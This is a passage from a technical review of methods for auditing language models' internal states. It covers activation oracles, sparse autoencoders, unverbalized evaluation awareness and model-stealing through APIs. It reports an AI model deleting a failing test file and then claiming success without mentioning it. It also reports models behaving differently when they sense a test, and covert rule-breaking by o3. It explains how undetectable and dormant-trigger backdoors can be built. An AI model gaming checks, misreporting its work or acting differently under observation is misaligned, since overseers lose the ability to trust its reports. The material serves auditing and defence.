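If g · x + b is 0.1, the function has the value 0.81. After the shift, the sum is 3.6 and the value is −0.81. Because all the functions change sign together, so does their weighted sum, and the classifier reverses its decision. Anyone who knows k can do this to any input. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the lists g from ordinary random numbers without k, even with all the weights and training data. The result for random ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero, depends on a different assumption, that sparse patterns in data are hard to find.

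In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier version of the attack with two standard Python libraries. In statistical tests, they found no detectable difference between the weights or the behaviour of clean and backdoored models. Collins and colleagues note that the construction assumes continuous inputs, to which an attacker can add a small amount. A prompt is a sequence of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot change it in this way.

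Neither white-box proof covers transformers, so the proofs rule out a detector that works on every neural network but leave open whether one could work on every language model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest neutralising backdoors instead of detecting them, for instance by adding random noise to each input so that the attacker's small change no longer has its effect. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large that change can be.

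## Reading internal states as concepts, and models that know they are being tested

Most probes and trigger scanners require the tester to decide in advance what kind of fault to look for. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders translate a model's internal state into words or concepts, without labelled examples of the fault. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used several of them to look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested when its answer does not say so.

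### Sparse autoencoders

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns a state x into a list f, with one entry for each feature in its dictionary of directions, and the decoder rebuilds the state from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. Researchers record a very large number of states from ordinary text and adjust the weights to minimise

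L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt state. The second penalizes every active entry, with a weight set by λ. The loss does not refer to lies, triggers or any other concept, so training needs no labels.

Take a state with two units, x = (3, 4), and a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two different lists rebuild this state perfectly. With λ = 0.1, their losses are

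f = (3, 4, 0): error 0 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.7
f = (0, 0, 5): error 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

Training favours the second list because it uses one feature where the first uses two. An encoder with the weights (1, −0.75), (−1.33, 1) and (1.67, 1.25) and the constants 0, 0 and −5 would produce the second list, apart from rounding. The penalty also makes entries slightly smaller than their true size, because an entry of 4.95 instead of 5 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

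The directions have no names after training. To name one, a person or another language model reads the passages on which its entry is highest. Suppose the first feature is highest on French text, the second on contracts and the third on French contracts. The state (3, 4) then comes from a French contract, but the "French" entry is zero. A tester who checked only that entry would conclude that the text was not French. Because of this problem, which researchers call feature absorption, an inactive feature is weak evidence that a concept is absent. An active feature is better evidence that the concept is present, especially if steering along its direction changes the output as one would expect from its name.

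A dictionary may also lack a concept. In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary of about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist described in 2020, needs no training at all. It takes the conversion from residual stream to next-token scores, which normally comes after the last layer, and applies it after an earlier layer i:

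pᵢ = softmax(W_U · norm(r⁽ⁱ⁾))

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream, norm rescales it and W_U is the model's final matrix. The result is a ranked list of tokens, as if the network had stopped at that layer. For "Diagnostic services play an", a tester could see at which layer "essential" first reaches the top.

Readings from early layers are often nonsense because their states are not yet in a form that the final matrix can decode. Tuned versions apply a learned correction for each layer. Both versions return separate tokens, so they are useful for finding a secret word but poor at expressing a thought such as "the user may be lying about their job". A tester can check a reading by altering the state and seeing whether the predicted word changes.

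### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word, "tree", without ever writing it. The tester records this model's activations on a prompt and gives them to the oracle with a question about the word.

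The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, the question and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds activation v to the state h at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the software adds (6, 8). This rescaling lets one oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples. Some asked about instructions hidden from the oracle, such as what tone an assistant had adopted. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded ones, which needs no labels because the text contains the answer. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

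The oracles recovered some secrets that did not appear in the prompt, even though none of their training examples came from a model with a secret. Each oracle started as a copy of the original model and then examined altered versions of that model. A tester examining a new model may have no unaltered original to copy.

An activation oracle's fluent answer may not be a reading of the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public Qwen3 oracles gave answers too vague to disprove, and invented details when pushed to be specific. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle works out the nearby text from the activations and then answers from that text. Anyone with the transcript could answer from the text without the activations.

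Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to train this habit away in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle saw only activations from the first part. With this and three smaller changes, the score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new oracles were more specific but still often invented details.

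Sampling the oracle repeatedly is an easy way to check its answers. On the Taboo task, 46.6% of single answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the items met that threshold. In 1,000 items, the filter would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, but discard many other right answers. Agreement shows only that the oracle is consistent. If the question suggests an answer, all ten samples may repeat it even if it is wrong.

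### Natural language autoencoders

A tester has to ask an oracle a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic removed this requirement by combining the free text of an oracle with the training goal of an autoencoder. Two copies of the model under study do the work:

- The verbalizer takes one activation h, in place of a token's embedding, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
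- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce h again. It keeps only the layers up to the one where h was recorded.

Both train to minimise the average squared error between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns from the error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

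The verbalizer and the reconstructor started as plain copies of the model and produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, listing what a language model would need to "think about" to predict the next word of a passage. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists. A further penalty kept the verbalizer's language from drifting too far during reinforcement learning.

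The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If the error is 0.24 and activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from their mean, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0. The summaries alone brought the Claude autoencoders to an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

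The method can uncover a problem without a question. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

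All this takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. By comparison, a linear probe needs one dot product per token.

### Is the description true?

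A good reconstruction shows that a description carries information about the activation, but not that every sentence in the description is true. The information may not even be in the ordinary meaning of the words, since the two networks could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French before reconstruction. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information does seem to be in the meaning.

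Invented details are a bigger problem. In one example, the description produced from a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. On average, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was not consistent enough to identify false claims reliably.

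These checks work because the researchers had the text. They had nothing similar to check against when a description claimed that the model was, say, planning to deceive a grader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this its central objection. A description is faithful if the state actually plays the role the description gives it in producing the output. Reconstruction can succeed because part of the description identifies the activation, while the part that says what the state is doing goes untested.

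An intervention tests that second part. When Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its state at the line break referred to a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's state. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", although the steering worked only about half the time. This is good evidence that the state held a planned rhyme, but most claims in an audit are harder to test.

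Researchers have also tried to change the training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that squared error can reward two descriptions equally even when one is more informative. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 or +1, equally often, and another fits −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, and the average squared error is about 1, but only the first description rules out 0. Their method, Flow-NLA, rewards the verbalizer for narrowing down the whole range of possible activations. On three families of open models, it kept the benefits of reconstruction while curbing the growth of invented claims. In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat during training, so this growth may depend on the model or how it is trained.

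Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal a model's hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled it, or expose fabrications it did not disclose. They also extended the method to draw on several layers and tokens, handle long transcripts better and make fewer false claims. Together, these extensions improved the results. Every test score rose early in training, but extended training lowered some of them, so a rising FVE does not guarantee a better auditing tool.

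### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only during tests can pass all of them. The simplest way to measure it is to search the model's answers and written reasoning for remarks about tests, but this misses recognition the model does not write down.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report it published with the model, Anthropic looked for both kinds. It used automated audits, in which another AI system plays the user in invented scenarios. A language model first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing. A verbalizer then described the activation at the start of each Mythos Preview turn, at the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its coming answer. A grader checked the descriptions for phrases such as "safety evaluation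 context with escalating user manipulation", which came from a scenario where Mythos Preview refused to help buy enriched uranium and discussed the danger as if it were real.

The card reports awareness in some form in 7.6% of turns. *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on the card, gives the breakdown from the chart: 6.5% of turns showed only internal signs, 0.8% showed awareness only in the text, and 0.3% showed both. Someone reading only the text would have noticed awareness in 1.1% of turns and missed about six in seven of the aware turns. But the verbalizer also missed nearly three-quarters of the turns in which the model mentioned a test. It read only one token, so it could easily miss a suspicion that arose later in the answer. A further 9.4% of turns were too ambiguous to classify.

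The 16% figure comes from a different model and a different measure. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, reports it for only one test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 could take destructive actions while coding. It is the share of runs marked as aware of being tested, though the model never mentioned a test in any of the runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and marked the run as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

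| Model | Figure | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 6.5% | Turns in filtered audits with internal signs only |
| Mythos Preview | 0.8% | The same turns, with awareness in the text only |
| Mythos Preview | About 29% | Separate conversations in those audits with unspoken awareness at some point |
| Mythos Preview | About 0.3% | Turns in real internal coding sessions (7 of about 2,700) |
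| Opus 4.6 | 16% | Runs of the destructive coding test |
| Opus 4.6 | 26% | Problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark |
| Opus 4.6 | 4% | Internal coding sessions (2 of 50) |
| Opus 4.6 | Under 1% | Conversations from ordinary users who had opted in to training |

The percentage rises with the number of chances a method has to find a sign. If the 50 descriptions were independent, each would need only about a 0.35% chance of containing a sign for 16% of runs to count as aware. A small rate of errors by the verbalizer or the grader could therefore produce the whole figure. The main reason to think it didn't is that the rates in ordinary use are low. Both of the flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations.

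Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed conditions that should affect a model's awareness of being tested. They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical spectrum into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise. On the six tests where they steered the model both towards and away from awareness, the measurement moved in the expected direction. They conclude that the measure is good for comparing conditions but that its absolute level means little.

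The blackmail test supports that caution, because the measured rate of unspoken test awareness ranged from low to very high depending on the tool. In this test, a model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it can use as a threat. With natural language autoencoders, unspoken signs of awareness were rarer than spoken ones. But the system card for Opus 4.6 reports very high rates of unspoken awareness on the same kind of test, where Anthropic used an activation oracle. Both studies sampled 50 tokens and counted a run if any of them showed a sign. Perhaps the oracle's question suggested the answer, or perhaps the autoencoder missed what the oracle found.

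A tester without internal access could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue for using activations instead because the question may cause the model to piece together clues it had not considered, and because a deceptive model may not answer honestly. They did not compare the two approaches, so the practical value of activations for this purpose is uncertain. Developers or attackers can also train a model so that internal detectors miss what it does.

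Evaluation awareness occurs in models other than Claude and in more than one generation of Claude. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested open-weight models on scenarios that invite misbehaviour and found almost no verbalized awareness in most of the models. Probes indicated that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that awareness remained significant in Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, and that the models did not always verbalize it.

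### Suppressing the awareness

To test whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, Anthropic subtracted directions for that awareness from the model's activations. For Opus 4.6, the researchers built four such directions from pairs of prompts. In one pair, one prompt stated that the assistant was undergoing testing and the other that it was having a conversation. They subtracted each direction at about the greatest strength that left the answers coherent. As controls, they used unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

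Only the testing-versus-conversation direction had a clear effect in the automated audits. Suppressing it moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse requested by users or in instructions. The rate rose above those of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5, all tested without steering. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, flattery and cooperation with deceiving a user all stayed near zero. Scores on two sets of biology tasks did not change, so the experiment gave no evidence of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

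Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview with three directions, for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour again increased moderately, with the largest effect on cooperation with misuse. The rate stayed below the rates for unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

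The results most obviously suggest that both models would help with misuse somewhat more often in real use than in the tests. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic offers another possible explanation. Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it might do the same with real requests. If so, suppressing the awareness removes a safeguard that would also have worked in real use.

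The near-zero results also offer limited reassurance. On the blackmail test, steering Opus 4.6 almost eliminated spoken awareness of being tested, but the activation oracle still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness. If the oracle was accurate, the experiment did not include a model that believed the scenario was real.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and let the model continue from the edited text. When they removed reasoning that showed awareness of being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. This change was larger and clearer than those Anthropic's experiments found in blackmail or sabotage, but the interventions, models, scenarios and definitions of misbehaviour all differed.

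A model can still be aware of a test after its written reasoning is edited, because the cues remain in the original prompt and the network can recognise them again. Montoya, Haskins and Adams show this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models trained to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in settings that look like tests. They resampled the reasoning until a detector found no mention of a test. A gap of 7.0% between test and real-use settings remained in a Nemotron model, and one of 65.3% in a smaller Qwen model. The increase in o3's covert actions may therefore understate how much awareness of being tested restrains it. The o3 experiment needed only the ability to read and edit the full written reasoning, which is grey-box access.

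### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts, particularly on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Peng and colleagues replied later that year that sparse autoencoders are for discovering unknown concepts, and that a test with a known target favours ordinary probes by design.

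A test with an unknown target is harder to arrange, but Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview came close. The model was told to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. It deleted a test file that its changes had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Verbalizer descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, including "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'", while the model's written reasoning never mentioned grading. The sparse autoencoder had active features for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to contain one. The verbalizer may instead have invented the grader, although so many repetitions make that less likely.

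In December 2025, the DeepMind team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which argued that researchers should stop pursuing a complete understanding of networks for its own sake and measure progress on tasks relevant to safety. Leo Gao of OpenAI responded by defending the more ambitious aim, arguing that researchers were still finding simpler and more faithful accounts of how networks compute. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the pragmatic approach "quietly broken" but concedes that pursuing full understanding is a slow bet whose benefits nobody can specify in advance.

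Anthropic's suppression experiments support the pragmatists' position, since they used simple differences between paired prompts and needed no dictionary. The Russian answers are stronger evidence for open-ended methods. A team that measured progress only on chosen tasks would have had little reason to build a detector for the model's mistaken belief that an English-speaking user was really Russian.

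## What a hosted model returns, and why its internal states cannot be worked out from it

Anthropic could trace the Russian answers to faulty training examples because it runs the model and can record its activations. A customer who sent the same English prompts would have received the Russian text and little else.

### What the interfaces return

Most testers reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends a request, and the provider's servers send back a reply with a fixed set of fields. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document these fields, and none of the documented fields contains activations.

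OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, lists log-probabilities and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning among the optional extras. Older models still return log-probabilities. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer confirms that a request for the 20 most probable tokens works with GPT-4.1 nano. Newer models return log-probabilities only when they don't reason before answering, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove them from any request that has reasoning switched on. Customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore never return log-probabilities.

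Anthropic's API returns the answer and, separately, blocks of thinking. According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning. The customer can read only a summary, written by a different model, and on Claude 5 and later models the block is empty unless the customer asks for the summary. The full reasoning arrives only as an encrypted string, which the customer sends back unchanged so that the model can continue its reasoning. The sample replies in the guide contain no log-probabilities.

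Google's API returns only the final output by default, but customers can also request summaries of the model's thoughts. Google's guide *Gemini thinking* states that each thought also comes with an "encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state". This sounds more like a neuron state than anything else the three companies return, but customers cannot decrypt it, and the guide does not explain whether it holds anything beyond the written reasoning.

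Google's position on log-probabilities has changed. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them for Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the reply gives each candidate token with its vocabulary number and log-probability. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user reports that the feature works with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Another user, LossFunctionary, asked in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* why Google's newer API had no log-probability field, and a reply on Google's forum called this "working as intended". Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, so the position for Gemini is less certain than for GPT-6.

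| Model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, in Waligóra's 2024 search for glitch tokens | Top 5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Top 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None, according to a user |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None in the sample replies |

Testers of OpenAI's most capable models can thus see less than testers of GPT-4 could in 2024. Waligóra's search and the trigger scanner BAIT both needed log-probabilities, so neither would work in its original form on GPT-6 Astra.

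### From the reply to the neurons

Could a tester work out the internal states from these replies? The argument that this is impossible runs as follows:

1. Neuron-state analysis needs the values of a model's internal units.
2. The interface returns only results that the provider computes from the output of the last layer.
3. Many different sets of internal values lead to the same results.
4. So nobody can determine the internal values from the results alone.

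Neuron-state analysis by definition requires a model's internal values. The interface returns only results produced after those values, because of how a transformer generates text. The software samples the tokens of the answer and the written reasoning using the last layer's logits, and another model writes any summary from those tokens.

A reply is also far too small to contain the neuron values. Llama-3.1-8B computes 458,752 of them per token, which take up about 7.3 million bits at two bytes each. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, about the size of one neuron value.

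The prompt and the weights determine the neuron values. The tester already knows the tokens they sent, so anyone who also worked out the weights could recompute every value. Since the weights are the same for every prompt, a tester might hope to work them out with enough queries, however small each reply is. The claim that many sets of internal values lead to the same results rules this out, so most of the argument depends on it.

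### Different neurons, same outputs

Take one gated neuron, with the value h = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x). Its layer adds h × w_out to the residual stream. Now multiply every weight in the input vector w_in by 10 and divide every weight in the output vector w_out by 10. (Programmers call these the neuron's "up" and "down" weights.) If the value was 5.7, then

Before: value 5.7, and the layer adds 5.7 × w_out
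After: value 57, and the layer adds 57 × (w_out / 10) = 5.7 × w_out

The recorded value is ten times as large, but the rest of the network receives the same numbers. This works with any nonzero factor c, including −1, which reverses the value's sign. With a factor of 2, even the rounding is normally identical, because computers double and halve numbers exactly. Each of the 458,752 neurons could have its own factor, so even a tester who knew the model's outputs perfectly could not tell whether a given neuron had the value 5.7, 57 or −5.7.

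The example proves that the tester cannot recover exact values, but this ambiguity alone matters little, because rescaling a neuron is like switching from metres to centimetres. If the factor is positive, the neuron's value stays the same number of standard deviations from its mean, and a linear probe trained on the rescaled model would learn a weight a tenth as large.

A dormant trigger is a more serious case. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added two neurons with identical input weights and opposite output weights to a toy network. Their contributions cancel, so every output stayed the same although the layer now had 34 neurons instead of 32. A small change turns such a pair into a backdoor. Let A and B be two gated neurons with the same gate and input vectors, and let their output vectors be v and −v. Then subtract 20t from B's gate vector, where t is a direction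 that appears in the residual stream only when the trigger is in the prompt. If A's gate product is 3 and its input product is 2, the result is

Ordinary prompt (t · x = 0): A = 5.7, B = 5.7, and the layer adds 5.7v − 5.7v = 0
Prompt with the trigger (t · x = 1): A = 5.7, B ≈ 0, and the layer adds 5.7v

The vector v could steer the model towards a harmful answer. Until someone uses the trigger, this model's text and probabilities match those of a model without the pair. A tester who could attach a hook would see two active neurons that always have the same activation and cancel each other's output, and could investigate them. In a real model, ordinary prompts would seldom have a component of exactly zero along t, so the match would only be close.

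Even with white-box access, a tester might not find such a trigger. In another of Khilar's toy networks, the inputs to a layer vary along only 8 of 64 dimensions. The layer's 32 neurons have weights for all 64, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in its first matrix can change without affecting any output. A trigger could rely on a direction that ordinary prompts never use. The neuron values on ordinary prompts would then be the same as without the trigger, so a hook would record nothing odd. The tester would have to examine the weights or find a prompt that uses that direction.

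Researchers have recovered nearly exact copies of small ReLU networks from queries alone, which is evidence against the claim that outputs leave a model's internals undetermined. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why these methods do not extend to commercial language models. The methods make tiny changes to numerical inputs, but a prompt consists of discrete tokens. They also cannot handle attention, normalization or units other than ReLU, and they need more precise outputs than an API returns. Commercial models are also orders of magnitude larger.

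The conclusion for language models therefore rests partly on proof and partly on the lack of a known method for working out internal states from outputs. Rescaling is always possible, and no finite set of queries rules out every trigger. But nobody has proved that a tester could learn nothing useful about a real transformer's middle layers from its outputs. Khilar leaves a theorem for realistic networks as an open problem.

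### What full logits would reveal

Suppose a provider returned the logits for the entire vocabulary. The model computes them as

y = W g

where g is the state after the last layer and W is the final matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Take a model with four tokens and a width of two, in which the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts might give

g = (1, 2): y = (1, 2, 3, −1)
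g = (2, 0): y = (2, 0, 2, 2)
g = (3, 2): y = (3, 2, 5, 1)

The third list of logits is the sum of the first two. However many prompts the tester sends, every list will be some combination of those two, because the state behind it has only two entries. The tester can therefore find the model's width, two, by counting the independent lists. With a real model, the tester has to send slightly more prompts than the model's width and allow for rounding errors. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, they measured 2,047.

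The tester can also work out W and g, but only up to an unknown linear map. For any invertible matrix A,

W g = (W A⁻¹)(A g)

In the example, doubling the first entry of every state and halving the first column of W would leave all the logits unchanged. Most models rescale the final state to a fixed length before applying W. Khilar shows that this rescaling narrows the ambiguity to a rotation, which remains no matter how many logits a tester collects.

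The ambiguity hardly matters for a linear probe, because any weighted sum of the entries of g is also a weighted sum of the logits. A tester with full logits could therefore train a probe on the last layer's state about as well as the developer could. The gain would be real but limited, because the last layer's state mainly serves to choose the next token. The lie detectors that Moustafa and colleagues tested read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Full logits would not give a tester that layer's state, and none of the three providers documents full logits as an output.

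Carlini and colleagues nonetheless reconstructed the full list of log-probabilities from commercial models. At the time, OpenAI's and Google's APIs returned a few log-probabilities and offered a "logit bias" setting, which let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers combined the two features over many requests to recover the rest. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the final matrices of two small models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They did not extract those versions' final matrices, which they estimated would cost between $2,000 and $8,000.

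In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the final matrix would have about 524 million entries, or 6.5% of the model's parameters. None of these belong to feed-forward neurons. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because everything below the final matrix passes through non-linear steps. Khilar argues that in the toy networks, the outputs don't contain the information, so a better technique could not recover it.

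The researchers told the providers about the attack in December 2023, according to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited requests that combined log-probabilities with a logit bias, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable. Charnock and colleagues still list this kind of leak among the security risks of grey-box access.

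Log-probabilities can also leak the number format of a model's logits. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 values from a single reply are enough to identify it. The softmax step shifts all the logits by the same amount, so they looked for a shift that turned every value back into a number the format could represent. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and GPT-4o used a 16-bit format.

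A provider can disguise some of these details, so even the width a tester measures might not be the real one. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding random numbers to its final state, with weights small enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged.

### If the outputs never differ

If two models give the same output on every possible input, as in the example of the rescaled neuron, the differences inside them don't affect users. The only practical exception is later training. Rescaling a neuron's weights changes how quickly training adjusts them, so an update could make the two models give different outputs.

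Testers never see every possible input, however. Suppose a tester sends a million randomly chosen prompts and finds no fault. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^1,000,000

which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million. The tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below that. A service that answers a billion similar prompts a day could still produce up to 3,000 faults a day. The calculation also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. An attacker who knows a trigger will use it on purpose, and then the tester's million clean answers are no protection.

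For a tester, internal states are mainly evidence of how a model would behave on inputs nobody has tried yet. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, trained paired models to act differently in some conversations. In other conversations, both models gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and honest from the other. Anyone who compared only the denials would have missed the difference in behavior.

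The value of evidence from a model's internal states depends on how well it predicts the model's behavior. If analyzing those states never found a fault earlier or with less effort than additional prompts did, a tester would lose little by working without that analysis.

### Stand-in models

A tester can pass a hosted model's transcripts through an open-weight model and record that model's activations instead. *AgentDecept* did this with Gemini's transcripts, and Wilson and Akrout's hallucination detector works the same way. The open-weight model responds only to the text, so the method suits faults that are visible in the text, such as a summary that contradicts its source. It cannot distinguish between the paired denials, because their words are identical.

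Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. Customers cannot use them on Claude or GPT-4 because the method needs the model's weights or hidden states. In *Nautilus Compass*, Wang (2026) built a substitute meant to warn when a coding assistant starts to drift, for example by ignoring a user's earlier instructions. A small open model turns each user prompt into a list of numbers, and the tool compares this list with those for short descriptions of good and bad working habits.

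The tool had an AUROC of 0.83 on prompts from real coding sessions, with a language model's judgments taken as the correct answers. Most of its accuracy depended on how Wang worded the descriptions. Rewriting general maxims as concrete actions raised the AUROC on an artificial test set from 0.51 to 0.79. But the tool scores the user's prompts rather than the assistant's internal state, so a sound model and a faulty one would get the same score if they received the same prompts.

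A copy trained to imitate the hosted model's answers would be a closer stand-in. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between copies with high accuracy, which perform as well as the original on some set of tasks, and copies with high fidelity, which give the same output on every input. Training on a collection of answers can produce high accuracy but does not guarantee high fidelity. Even a copy with perfect fidelity could have different neurons, so an unusual state in the copy might have no counterpart in the original.

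Imitation is also likely to leave out dormant behavior, because the copy's training data contains no examples of it. The clean-model comparison of Haselhorst and colleagues relies on this omission, even though their clean model learned from the suspect's activations, which contain far more information than the answers a customer could collect. A tester who searched an imitation would therefore probably find no backdoor, even if the original had one.

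Open-weight stand-ins are more useful for developing methods. A researcher can plant a fault in one, check whether a detector finds it, and then ask a provider to run the detector on the hosted model.

### Asking the model

If a tester asks a hosted model about its internal states, the reply is just another output, and many different internal values could produce the same words. There is also no reason to expect a model to list 458,752 neuron values correctly.

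A yes-or-no question works much better. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models whether they had just responded truthfully. Although the models had been trained to lie, the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" detected lies about as well as the researchers' best activation probe, so self-report could fully replace activations for this purpose.

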